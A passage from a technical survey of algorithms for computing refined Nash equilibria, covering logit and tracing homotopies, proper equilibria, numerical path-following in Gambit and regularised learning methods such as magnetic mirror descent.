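| Moves in the longest play | Actions per decision | Median time, dilated | Median time, merged | Failures, dilated | Failures, merged | Failures, normal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.1 s | 8.0 s | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 2 | 34 s | 39 s | 5% | 0% | 100% |
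| 7 | 2 | 227 s | 574 s | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 1,753 s | – | 45% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 23 s | 24 s | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 195 s | 341 s | 15% | 35% | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | – | – | 70% | 80% | 100% |

In the smallest setting, the normal-form method was far slower, taking 340 seconds, although its system had slightly fewer unknowns. A likely reason is that sequence-form payoffs take less computation, because a pair or triple of sequences contributes only if it leads to an ending, whereas every combination of plans has a payoff.

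The sequence-form methods also scale poorly. Each additional move multiplied the median time of the dilated version by between four and eight. The longest successful runs took 1,800 seconds, which suggests a half-hour time limit. If so, many of the failures in the largest settings may be runs that were too slow rather than runs in which the program lost the path. With 20 games per setting, a difference of 5 percentage points is a single game, but the gap between 45% and 95% shows that two exact descriptions of the same path can perform very differently.

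A second type of four-player game was easier, despite having up to 50 moves. The trees must be narrow, because a full 50-move tree with two actions per decision would have about 10¹⁵ endings. The normal-form method failed in all 160 of these games. The dilated version failed in 5% to 25% of games, depending on the setting, and the merged version in 0% to 20%. With two actions per decision, the dilated version's median time rose from 9 seconds for 10 moves to 591 seconds for 50. Difficulty therefore depends on how widely the tree branches as well as on the number of moves.

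### Games without a fixed end

A stochastic game can continue forever, so its tree may be infinite. The game becomes manageable if strategies depend only on the current state. The aim is then to find a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which such strategies are optimal from every state, including states that are never reached in equilibrium.

The agent logit model extends to these games by treating each player in each state as a separate agent. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next period. The value of action a to player i in state s is

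Qᵢ(s, a) = uᵢ(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a)Vᵢ(s′),

where both the current payoff and the probability of moving to state s′ are averages over the other players' choices. Vᵢ(s′) is the player's expected total payoff from s′ onward. The player chooses a with probability proportional to exp(λQᵢ(s, a)), and Vᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) under these probabilities. The unknowns are therefore one probability for each action and one value for each player in each state, however long the game lasts.

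Values and choices must be solved together because future mistakes lower the value of continuing. Suppose a single player can stop and receive 1, or wait, receive nothing now and face the same choice next period, with discount factor δ = 0.9. At λ = 0 the player stops half the time, and the value of the game is 0.5/(1 − 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.909. At λ = 5 the player stops with probability 0.670 and the value is 0.953. At λ = 20 the probability is 0.900 and the value is 0.989. Both tend to 1 as λ grows. Waiting also becomes more valuable as λ grows, because the player is less likely to delay again by mistake.

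When λ is zero, play is uniform in every state and the values solve a system of linear equations, so the starting point is unique. A branch connects this point to a single Markov perfect equilibrium. The limiting strategies are optimal in rarely visited states because, as in finite trees, the logit rule compares actions as if play had already reached the state.

Later methods for stochastic games alter the game in other ways. Cao and Dang cite two that compute stationary equilibria, a 2022 interior-point method by Dang, Herings and Li and a 2023 logarithmic tracing procedure by Eibelshäuser and colleagues. The choice of alteration still matters when there are ties. If players repeat the simultaneous version of the running example every period, their current actions do not affect the future, so the Markov logit path ends at the same even mixture of L and R as in the one-shot game. Excluding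 that endpoint requires a refinement such as the perfect stationary equilibrium of Li and colleagues.

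## Reaching proper equilibria

On the paths to perfect equilibria, the analyst fixes the relative sizes of the mistakes in advance. A method for reaching a proper equilibrium has to keep ranking the mistakes along the path by how much they reduce the player's payoff, and the number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of choices.

### Myerson's three-by-three game

Myerson used an example to show that perfection can be too weak. Dán (2025), in *Lecture 04*, a set of university slides, works through the game. Two players each choose X, Y or Z, and both receive the same payoff:

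| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Z | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The Nash equilibria are (X, X), (Y, Y) and (Z, Z). Y weakly dominates Z, so (Z, Z) is not perfect.

To test (Y, Y), suppose the opponent intends Y but plays X with probability α and Z with probability γ. Then X earns α − 9γ and Y earns −7γ, so Y is at least as good as X whenever γ is at least α/2. If both mistakes have probability ε, X earns −8ε and Y earns −7ε, and Z is far worse. Y is then the only best reply, so (Y, Y) is perfect.

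But when the opponent almost always plays Y, choosing X by mistake barely reduces a player's payoff, while choosing Z reduces it by about 7. In an ε-proper profile, γ is therefore at most εα. The advantage of X over Y, α − 2γ, is then at least α(1 − 2ε), which is positive for small ε. Y would therefore have to be much rarer than X. This contradicts the assumption that the players almost always choose Y, so only (X, X) is proper.

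Without Z, X would weakly dominate Y and (X, X) would be the only perfect equilibrium. Adding Z, which is itself weakly dominated, makes (Y, Y) perfect as well, because perfection allows a mistaken choice of Z to be as likely as a mistaken choice of X.

A method designed for perfect equilibria can end at (Y, Y). Van den Elzen and Talman's pivoting algorithm, started from uniform play, gives each choice a minimum probability of t/3. Y is the best reply at the start, and its advantage over X is t/3 at every later point, so the players never switch.

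### When logit choice ranks mistakes correctly

The logit path also starts from uniform play, where X earns −8/3, Y earns −7/3 and Z earns −23/3. Y therefore leads at first. Both players use the same probabilities along the path:

| λ | X | Y | Z | Advantage of X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 |
| 0.05 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.273 | −0.184 |
| 0.108 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 |
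| 0.2 | 0.460 | 0.437 | 0.104 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.429 | 0.008 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.156 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.844 |

Y is at first a better choice than X only because it loses less when the opponent plays Z. Z's payoffs are so low that its probability falls quickly, and once that probability is less than half of X's, X becomes the better choice. This happens at λ ≈ 0.108, and the path then continues to (X, X).

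Near the end of the path, Y earns about 1 less than X, and Z earns about 10 less. Their probabilities are roughly exp(−λ) and exp(−10λ), so Z becomes vanishingly rare relative to Y. More generally, if one choice earns at least d less than another all along the path, its probability is at most exp(−λd) times the other's. If unequal payoffs always differ by at least some fixed d > 0 along the path, the profile is ε-proper with ε = exp(−λd), and every limit is a proper equilibrium.

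The argument fails if a payoff gap shrinks to zero. In the earlier game, player 1 does best with T and loses 10 by slipping to M or 1 by slipping to B. Player 2 prefers L against M and R against B. Logit choice correctly makes B far more likely than M, so R is better for player 2, but only by about exp(−λ). Player 2's choice depends on this advantage multiplied by λ, which is 0.00045 at λ = 10, so player 2 still chooses L almost half the time. The path ends at T with an even mixture of L and R, which is perfect but not proper.

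### One strategy for every ranking

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens gave a construction that ranks mistakes however small the payoff gaps are. Hansen and Lund (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium*, describe it as an auxiliary game. A player picks an order for their choices, and the order determines the probability of each choice. With three choices, the probabilities are proportional to 1, ε and ε², from first to last. The player may also randomise among the six possible orders.

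Every optimal order puts choices with higher payoffs first, so a choice that earns less than another has at most ε times the other's probability. If two choices tie, the player can mix orders to divide their combined probability between them. An equilibrium of the auxiliary game therefore gives an ε-proper equilibrium of the original game. The construction avoids the failure of logit choice because the probabilities depend on the ranking of payoffs but not on the size of the gaps between them.

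At ε = 1 all the orders give uniform play, so a path can start there and follow the equilibria as ε falls. In Myerson's game, the symmetric path is as follows:

| ε | X | Y | Z | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Y ranks first and ε falls |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | X and Y tie, and ε rises |
| 0.707 | 0.453 | 0.320 | 0.227 | X ranks first and ε falls |
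| 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 | ε continues to 0 |

The turning point occurs because X and Y tie only when X is twice as likely as Z. To make X more likely while keeping this tie, the players must also make Z more likely, which requires a larger ε.

*A path-following procedure to find a proper equilibrium of finite games* (1993), by Yoshitsugu Yamamoto, turned this idea into an algorithm for any number of players. According to Hou and colleagues, the algorithm uses Kohlberg and Mertens's strategy sets and follows a piecewise differentiable path. The path has kinks where the ranking changes, as in the table.

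### Avoiding the list of permutations

A player with ten choices can order them in 3,628,800 ways. The mixtures of these orders form a convex set called a permutahedron, which linear constraints can describe directly. The constraints require every group of k choices to have a total probability of at least the sum of the k smallest values. Ten choices still require 1,022 of these lower bounds.

Troels Bjerre Sørensen showed in 2012 that extra variables reduce the description to polynomial size. A sorting network, which is a fixed list of pairwise comparisons that sorts any set of numbers, gives such a description. For each comparison of p and q, one adds variables p′ and q′ that satisfy

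p′ + q′ = p + q, p′ ≤ p and p′ ≤ q.

The final variables must equal the prescribed probabilities in increasing order. A simple network for ten choices needs only 45 comparisons.

With two players, adding these constraints to the linear complementarity problem keeps it linear. Lemke's method can then solve it with ε as a symbol, as it does for quasi-perfect equilibria, and give every probability as a function of ε. In Myerson's game, for example, X has probability 1/(1 + ε + ε²). Hansen and Lund call these formulas a symbolic proper equilibrium. They describe the mistakes that justify the equilibrium, and setting ε to zero gives the equilibrium itself. Hansen and Lund extended the method to polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every opponent and adds up the payoffs. Expected payoffs in these games remain linear for any number of players.

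In *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, Miltersen and Sørensen find a proper equilibrium of a zero-sum game in normal form by solving a series of linear programs, without following a path of equilibria. The number of programs grows only in proportion to the number of pure strategies, and each is about as large as the usual program for a Nash equilibrium.

For general games with more players, Cao, Chen and Dang (2023), in *A Differentiable Path-Following Method with a Compact Formulation to Compute Proper Equilibria*, construct a smooth path by adding square-root barriers to the payoffs. The slope of √x becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so the barrier keeps every probability positive. But placed directly on the probabilities, such a barrier does not rank mistakes strictly enough. With a term τ Σ √x(a), an action that yields d less than the best one has probability of about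 τ²/(4d²). A mistake that loses 7 is then 49 times rarer than one that loses 1, but this ratio stays the same as τ shrinks, while properness requires it to grow without bound. With a logarithmic barrier the ratio is only 7. The ranking must therefore come from the conditions for an ε-proper equilibrium, which Cao and colleagues formulate with a polynomial number of variables and equations.

They also define an approximation that takes less computation, the perfect d-proper equilibrium, which relaxes the requirements of properness but keeps Selten's perfection. In their numerical examples, this equilibrium was still proper even when d was rather large.

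### Ranking sequences instead of plans

A game tree has too many plans for these constraints. The sequence form avoids listing the plans, but properness in the normal form compares every plan with every other. In their work on proper equilibria, Hou and colleagues compare sequences instead.

They illustrate it with a game in which player 1 chooses E or C, and player 2 chooses l or r without seeing that choice. E gives player 1 a payoff of 0 if player 2 chooses l and 6 if player 2 chooses r. After C, player 1 moves again. If player 2 chose l, player 1 gets 4 from R₁ and 2 from L₁. If player 2 chose r, player 1 gets 5 from R₂ and 1 from L₂.

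Suppose player 2 chooses l and r with equal probability. In the sequence form, E contributes 3 to player 1's expected payoff, R₁ contributes 2 and R₂ contributes 2.5. E makes the largest single contribution, but a plan with C, R₁ and R₂ yields 4.5 in total. Each sequence should therefore be compared by the highest expected payoff that player 1 can get from any plan that includes it. This maximum is 4.5 for each of C, R₁ and R₂, 3.5 for L₁, 3 for E and 2.5 for L₂.

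A realisation plan is ε-proper if every sequence has positive probability and any sequence with a lower maximal payoff than another has at most ε times its probability. Hou and colleagues prove that the limits of such plans correspond exactly to the proper equilibria of the normal form. With ε = 0.01, L₁ can have probability 0.01, E 0.0001 and L₂ 0.000001. These three numbers determine the realisation plan but leave the probability of one complete plan free. Setting the probability of C with both L₁ and L₂ to 10⁻⁸ ranks all five plans:

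| Player 1's plan | Expected payoff | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, R₁, R₂ | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| C, L₁, R₂ | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| E | 3 | 10⁻⁴ |
| C, R₁, L₂ | 2.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
| C, L₁, L₂ | 1.5 | 10⁻⁸ |

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, independently found a related solution. They prove that computing a best reply within Kohlberg and Mertens's strategy sets is intractable in game trees, and they show why ranking single decisions is enough. Suppose a player makes three separate decisions, where mistakes reduce the payoff by 1, 2 and 4 and have probabilities of about ε, ε² and ε³. Making the first two mistakes together reduces the payoff by 3, so this combination should have a probability between ε² and ε³, such as ε²·⁵. The player can move that much probability to the combined plan from each of the two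 plans with a single mistake, and add the same amount to the plan with no mistakes. This leaves the probability of a mistake at each decision unchanged. A combination always reduces the payoff by at least as much as its worst mistake does alone, so there is always enough probability to move.

A weaker concept, quasi-proper equilibrium, ranks only moves at the same information set. Hansen and Lund's *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) adapts the permutahedron constraints to it. In the game above, quasi-proper equilibrium would require L₁ to be rarer than R₁ and L₂ rarer than R₂, but it would not rank L₁ against L₂. That ranking matters to player 2, who gains 2 by choosing r if player 1 chooses L₁ but loses 1 if player 1 chooses L₂.

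This comparison also explains why the game has three proper equilibria. If player 2 chooses l with probability q, player 1 loses 2q by choosing L₁ and 4(1 − q) by choosing L₂. When q is above 2/3, L₂ is the smaller mistake and therefore the more likely one, which makes l better for player 2. When q is below 2/3, L₁ is more likely and r is better, and player 1 switches to E once r is likely enough. The equilibria are (E, r), C with R₁ and R₂ against l, and the same plan against the mixture with q = 2/3. At q = 2/3 the two losses are equal, so properness allows any ratio between the probabilities of the two mistakes, including one that leaves player 2 indifferent. When Hou and colleagues followed paths from different starting points in this game, they reached different proper equilibria.

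### Smooth paths for game trees

To compute these equilibria, Hou and colleagues impose lower bounds on the probabilities of groups of sequences. In the example, L₁, L₂ and E must each have probability at least δ³, any two must total at least δ³ + δ², and all three must total at least δ³ + δ² + δ. Against an even mixture of l and r, player 1's best reply gives L₂ probability δ³, E probability δ² and L₁ probability δ. The bounds produce this ranking without the analyst having to know it in advance. The proper equilibria are exactly the limits of Nash equilibria of games with bounds of this kind.

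A group of sequences cannot include all the moves at an information set, or both a sequence and one of its extensions. Even with these restrictions, the number of groups can grow exponentially. Ten parallel information sets with two moves each give 59,048 groups. As with the permutahedron, extra variables reduce the description to polynomial size.

The path combines these bounds with a regularisation of weight c(t) = exp(1 − 1/t), as in the methods for perfect equilibria. Let y(S) be the amount by which the total probability of a group S exceeds its bound. The logarithmic version adds terms in ln y(S) to the payoffs, and the entropy version adds terms in y(S) ln y(S). Both can start from any realisation plan that gives every sequence positive probability. The size δ is proportional to t, and a factor of 1 − t removes the bounds at the start so they cannot conflict with the starting point.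 For almost every small random shift of the equations, the path is smooth and its limits are proper, by the error-bound argument used for perfect equilibria.

The exponential weight c(t) is even more important here because the smallest bounds are high powers of t. If a player has twenty free probabilities, the smallest bound is of order t²⁰. Ignoring constant factors, c(t) falls below this bound only when t is less than about 0.011. At larger t, the regularisation can outweigh the rarest mistakes.

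Hou and colleagues tested both versions on two types of random game tree, with 20 games in each setting and the same payoff range and success criterion as in the perfect-equilibrium experiments. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Tree type | Players | Moves in the longest play | Actions per decision | Median time, logarithmic | Median time, entropy | Failures, logarithmic | Failures, entropy |
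|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 15 s | 26 s | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 148 s | 328 s | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1,561 s | 2,516 s | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 74 s | 162 s | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 307 s | 1,077 s | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2,234 s | – | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2,328 s | – | 5% | 100% |

The logarithmic version had the lower median time in every setting, and it usually needed fewer steps too. In the two-player games of the first type with three actions, it needed more steps (a median of 547, against 421 for the entropy version) but was still faster because its steps took less time.

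The entropy version probably failed completely in the last two settings because of the time limit. The longest successful run in any setting took 3,488 seconds, which suggests a limit of an hour. With six moves, the entropy version was about 3.5 times slower than the logarithmic one. At the same ratio, it would need about two hours with seven moves.

Going from six moves to seven raised the logarithmic version's median number of steps only from 267 to 402, but its median time rose sevenfold. Most of the extra time came from each step taking longer, because the number of unknowns grew from 386 to 705.

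## Following the path on a computer

When a path curves, a program can only compute separate points on it. The usual technique is a predictor-corrector method, which estimates the next point by moving straight ahead and then corrects the estimate so that it lies on the curve.

### One step along the curve

Let z contain all the unknowns, including λ, and let H(z) = 0 be the system of equations, which has one equation fewer than it has unknowns. For the logit branch, Bland and Turocy use the logarithms of the choice probabilities together with λ. The program starts at uniform play with λ = 0 and repeats five steps:

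1. Compute the tangent, a direction v of length one with H′(z)v = 0. Here H′ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Two opposite directions satisfy this equation, and the program takes the one that continues forwards.
2. Step along the tangent by a length h, to the predicted point z + hv.
3. Correct the prediction with Newton's method, which replaces z with z − H′(z)⁺H(z). The matrix H′(z)⁺, called the pseudoinverse, gives the shortest move that solves the linearised equations. Repeat until the equations hold to a set tolerance.
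4. Adjust the step length. Increase h if the corrections converged quickly and reduce it if they converged slowly. If they failed, return to the last accepted point and try a shorter step.
5. Test for stopping, for instance by computing the largest regret. If it is still too large, go back to step 1.

Close to a solution, each Newton correction roughly doubles the number of correct digits, so the prediction only has to be close enough for the corrections to converge. The Jacobian can also be inexact. Bland and Turocy's sample program computes it once per step, for the prediction, and reuses it for all the corrections. This saves a lot of time because the Jacobian contains the derivative of every strategy's expected payoff with respect to every opposing strategy, and in Gambit, computing expected payoffs takes far longer than the linear algebra. With two players, these derivatives are constants,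 so the exact Jacobian takes almost no extra time to compute.

### Passing a turning point

The program treats λ like any other unknown and measures h along the curve in the space of all the unknowns. This lets it follow the curve past a turning point, where λ reverses direction. In the coordination game that pays 1.1 for matching on A, one curve leads from the equilibrium where both players choose B to a turning point at λ ≈ 2.29, and then to the mixed equilibrium. The table shows two steps of length 0.03 near the turning point, each with one Newton correction. For readability, it uses the probability p of A instead of its logarithm.

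| | p | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Point on the curve | 0.265 | 2.300 |
| First prediction | 0.290 | 2.283 |
| After correction | 0.291 | 2.290 |
| Second prediction | 0.321 | 2.287 |
| After correction | 0.315 | 2.295 |

On the curve, λ falls and then rises, while p increases throughout. Both predicted values of λ are lower than the value at the fold, and this curve has no solution at those values. If the program held λ fixed during the correction, Newton's method would fail or jump to the other curve, at p ≈ 0.87. The shortest correction also changes λ, so it returns to the right curve.

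Simple annealing changes λ in fixed steps and solves the equations at each step, starting from the last solution. It therefore breaks down at every fold, including any on the principal branch. It can also fail where there is no fold if it solves the equations by repeatedly replacing each strategy with its logit reply. Bland (2026) warns in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* that this iteration is unstable in many games. The two-by-two game at the start of the first section has only one logit equilibrium at each λ, but once λ exceeds about 1.7, repeated replies circle around it instead of approaching it.

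### Simplicial methods

Herings and Peeters distinguish predictor-corrector methods, which approximately follow the exact path, from simplicial methods, which replace the path with a piecewise linear approximation and follow that exactly. A simplicial method divides the space of t and the strategy profiles into simplices, which are triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It computes exact payoffs at the corners and interpolates linearly between them, so the approximate path inside each simplex is a straight line, which the method follows by pivoting. The line leaves through a face that the simplex shares with exactly one neighbour, and the method continues in that neighbour. Because the number of simplices is finite and the path can't revisit a face, it must reach the end. In their illustration, a two-by-two game has a grid of 48 tetrahedra, and the algorithm generates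 13 faces on the way to an approximate equilibrium.

This approach needs no derivatives, handles kinks, and can resolve exact ties with a tie-breaking rule. Its accuracy depends on the size of the simplices. With four players and six choices each, the space has 21 dimensions, so halving the mesh size produces about two million times as many simplices. The method visits only the simplices along the path, but Hou and colleagues still cite the computation and storage that fine subdivisions require as a reason for developing smooth methods.

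The Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) describes Gambit's simplicial solver, which finds an approximate solution on a coarse grid, uses it as the starting point on a finer one, and repeats this until the largest regret is small. Each restart follows a new path, so the final equilibrium need not be the one that a particular homotopy selects. Herings and van den Elzen's simplicial method instead approximates the linear tracing path. If that path is unique, the approximation converges to it as the mesh shrinks.

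### Numerical hazards

Double precision, the usual number format, keeps about 16 digits and rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻³²³ to zero, including the probabilities of inferior choices at large λ. Taking the logarithm of such a zero or dividing by it can produce undefined values or a crash. The changelog on the Gambit Project's *Install* page says that version 16.6.0 fixed a fault of this kind, which shut down the graphical interface when probabilities fell below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Programs can avoid the problem by storing the logarithms of the probabilities, as Turocy's algorithm for sequential equilibria does. Subtracting the best payoff from every payoff before computing exponentials of λ times payoffs also prevents numbers that are too large, and it leaves all ratios unchanged.

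Logarithms also improve the predictions. With a single decision maker, the difference between two log-probabilities is λ times a fixed payoff difference, so a tangent step predicts every ratio exactly and Newton's method only has to make the probabilities sum to one. In a game, the prediction is wrong only to the extent that the other players' adjustments change along the step. But the path is infinitely long in these coordinates, so a fixed step length would require far too many steps. If the printed values of λ rise by small, equal amounts, the user should let the step length grow.

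The Jacobian can also become nearly singular, meaning that its rows are almost linearly dependent. Tiny errors in the equations then cause large errors in the solution. This happens close to a point where branches cross, such as λ = 2 in the coordination game with equal payoffs. The step length may shrink towards zero, or the path may turn round and retrace earlier points. The small random shift described earlier can remedy this. Since version 16.2.0, Gambit has used perturbations at such crossings and tried to keep a consistent orientation, to prevent runs that loop or reverse. Repeating the run with different shifts shows whether the endpoint changes.

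Some programs introduce near-singularity by minimising the sum of squared errors in the equations. Bland and Turocy advise against this because it roughly squares the condition number, the factor by which the problem can magnify relative errors. In double precision, squaring a condition number of 10⁸ reduces the number of reliable digits from about eight to none.

The failure that is hardest to notice is a long step that lands on another branch. In the earlier coordination game with the payoff of 1.1, the principal branch leads to A. From uniform play, a step of length 3 predicts p = 0.537 at λ ≈ 3. Newton's method with λ held at 3 then converges within a few corrections to p = 0.434, which lies on the other branch. If the program follows that branch towards larger λ, it ends at the mixed equilibrium without any error message. A first step half as long leads to the correct point, p = 0.584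 at λ = 1.5.

The jump can be detected from the size of the correction. The prediction raises the log-odds of A by 0.15, and the first correction lowers them by 0.42. A program should reject a step when the correction is large compared with the step itself or when the tangent suddenly changes direction. The user can also repeat the run with a smaller first step and slower growth, and compare the endpoints.

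Sometimes the aim is to reach another branch. A predictor-corrector program can follow that branch only from a known solution on it, which may be hard to find. Bland instead draws strategy profiles at random from a distribution that peaks wherever the logit equations hold. In a two-by-two game whose three logit equilibria at λ = 1.5 lie on two separate branches, simulations from different starting points find all three. The method is slower and less precise than path following, so Bland recommends it only where path following is inconvenient. Its output can also provide a starting point for following the second branch.

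### When the regularisation disappears into rounding

Paths to perfect and proper equilibria often use the weight c(t) = exp(1 − 1/t), which quickly becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic:

| t | c(t) | Effect in double precision with payoffs of order one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | none |
| 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | about half the digits of the regularisation term are lost |
| 0.026 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | adding c(t) to a payoff of 1 leaves it unchanged |
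| 0.0013 | below 10⁻³²³ | c(t) itself becomes zero |

Rescaling the payoffs hardly helps. With payoffs in the thousands, the weight falls below the rounding error at t ≈ 0.032 instead of 0.026. Below that value of t, the program is in effect solving the game with deliberate mistakes and no regularisation. Its equilibria still approach perfect equilibria as t falls, but the path may have corners and the best replies may not be unique. Newton's corrections may then stop shrinking, or the probabilities of tied choices may vary erratically from one point to the next.

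This is harmless if the mistakes have already broken every tie. In the running example, L's probability is practically one by t = 0.1. But on the path to a proper equilibrium with twenty free probabilities, c(t) falls below the smallest mistake only when both are about 10⁻³⁹. Double precision becomes too coarse long before the ranking of the rarest mistakes takes effect.

Rewriting the equations without logarithms or fractions, as Hou did, keeps them defined when c(t) is zero but does not recover the lost digits. The user can check whether the best replies have stopped changing by t ≈ 0.03. If they have not, the program needs higher-precision arithmetic or, in a two-player game, one of the exact methods that treat ε as a symbol.

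### Gambit's logit solver on a game of Selten's

Gambit's logit solver uses the procedure above, with a first step of 0.03 along the curve. Each later step is at most 10% longer or shorter than the one before it. The run stops when no player's regret exceeds 10⁻⁸ times the difference between the game's largest and smallest payoffs. For a game tree, the solver follows the agent logit path unless the user asks for the reduced normal form with the switch -S.

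The documentation shows a run on a game from Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Player 1 can stop the game or go on. If player 1 goes on, player 2 can end the game or pass the move back, and player 1 then chooses r or l. The payoffs come from the Gambit Project's *The strategic game (.nfg) file format, payoff version*:

| | End | Pass |
|---|---|---|
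| Stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Go, then r | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Go, then l | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

At uniform play, the curve's tangent has a length of 1.312 per unit of λ, so the first step should raise λ by 0.03/1.312 ≈ 0.0229. The first printed value is 0.022853. The increases in λ then grow by about 10% from line to line, and near the end of the run λ itself rises by 10% per line. At this rate, λ passes one million in about 160 steps. A constant step of 0.03 would require about 50 million steps.

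The first and last rows below come from the printed run, and the others from solving the logit equations at intermediate values:

| λ | Probability of Go, then l | Probability of End |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3.3 | 0.170 | 0.735 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.536 |
| 24,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5004 |
| 1,077,014 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.50001 |

Player 2 first leans towards End and then returns to an even mixture, for the same reason as in the running example. If player 1 plays "Go, then l" with a small probability x, End earns 2x more than Pass. As λ grows, x shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ², so λ times this advantage tends to zero. The probability x does not fall exponentially, because "Go, then l" earns as much as Stop against an even mixture. "Go, then r" always earns one unit less than Stop, so its probability does fall exponentially. At λ = 735,615, it is about 10⁻³¹⁹⁴⁷³, which the program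 prints as 0.

The endpoint is perfect in the normal form. The Nash equilibria pair Stop with any mixture of End and Pass that gives Pass a probability of at most 1/2, and no strategy in them is weakly dominated. An even mixture is a best reply if player 1 plays "Go, then r" by mistake twice as often as "Go, then l", since End and Pass then give player 2 the same payoff. But the mistakes along the logit path don't occur in this ratio. "Go, then r" lowers player 1's payoff by one unit and "Go, then l" lowers it by almost nothing, so properness requires r to be far rarer than l. End is then better for player 2, and the only proper equilibrium is Stop with End.

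The even mixture also fails in the game tree, which the Gambit Project includes in its documentation. It is not subgame perfect there, and so it is not perfect in Selten's sense for trees. At the last move, l gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and r gives 0, so player 2 should expect l after passing and choose End for certain. On the tree with its default setting, the solver would follow agent logit equilibria, in which the probability of Pass falls roughly like exp(−2λ), and would return End. With the table, or with the switch -S, the same program returns an even mixture.

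The documented run also seems to come from an older version than the 16.6.0 in its heading. The payoff range is 3, so the current rule stops the run once regret is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. Player 2's regret is almost equal to x and reaches that level at λ ≈ 24,000. The printed run continues to the first point beyond one million, which was the default limit on λ in a 2010 version of Gambit. A current run should print about 40 fewer lines and end with a probability of about 0.5004 for End.

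### Current software

As of December 2026, Gambit's latest full release is 16.7.0, from July 2026. A test version, 17.0.0-beta.1, followed in September, although the Gambit Project's installation page lists it as the current stable release. This beta adds Herings and Peeters's smooth tracing method, so users can compare the logit and tracing selections in one program. The next test version will report each branch crossing the logit solver finds and how the solver handled it, which will help users notice when a perturbation may have determined the result.

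The Gambit Project's manual also lists solvers that use pivoting, simplicial subdivision and Govindan and Wilson's method, but none for perfect or proper equilibria of general games. Someone who wants the guarantees of the perturbed paths has to program the equations for those paths and combine them with a predictor-corrector routine. Bland and Turocy supply one in Python for logit equilibria, and Herings and Peeters used HOMPACK, a Fortran package with three such routines.

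For stochastic games, sgamesolver offers logarithmic tracing. Nashpy is a Python library for two-player games. Its code was last updated in November 2025, according to ecosyste.ms.

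## Regularised learning in large games

Newton's method is impractical for very large games. A game with seven players and 21 choices each has 1.8 billion outcomes, and a poker tree can have more information sets than a computer can store. For games of this size, researchers use learning methods, in which each player repeatedly estimates the payoffs of their choices and shifts probability towards the better ones.

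Regularisation stabilises this process but also biases the result. One way to remove the bias is to reduce τ, which follows a path of regularised equilibria. The other is to keep τ fixed and repeatedly move the reference strategy, which is the strategy the regularisation pulls the player towards.

### Learning with a fixed regularisation

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, introduced a method called magnetic mirror descent. Let x be a player's current strategy, w the reference strategy (the "magnet"), u(a) the current expected payoff of choice a, and η the step size. With entropy regularisation, the new probability of a is proportional to

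[x(a) · w(a)^(ητ) · exp(ηu(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

If the strategy stops changing, x(a) is proportional to w(a)exp(u(a)/τ), which is the logit formula with reference weights w. Sokota and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games the method converges linearly to this equilibrium, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update.

The game of matching pennies shows why τ matters. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players mix evenly. Let a and b be the players' log-odds of showing heads. Near the equilibrium, with a uniform reference, the updates are approximately

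a′ = (a + ηb)/(1 + ητ) and b′ = (b − ηa)/(1 + ητ).

Each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²)/(1 + ητ). Without regularisation (τ = 0), this factor is greater than 1 for every step size, so the strategies spiral outwards. With a small positive τ, they converge only if η is below about 2τ. The best step size is η = τ, and halving the distance then takes 2 updates at τ = 1, 139 at τ = 0.1 and almost 14,000 at τ = 0.01. In most games, a smaller τ brings the regularised equilibrium closer to a Nash equilibrium but makes learning slower and less stable.

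Optimistic methods need fewer updates. They add an intermediate step that predicts the next payoffs, so η can stay the same as τ shrinks. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) proves an error bound for such a method in zero-sum game trees. For matching pennies at τ = 0.01, the bound halves about every 390 updates.

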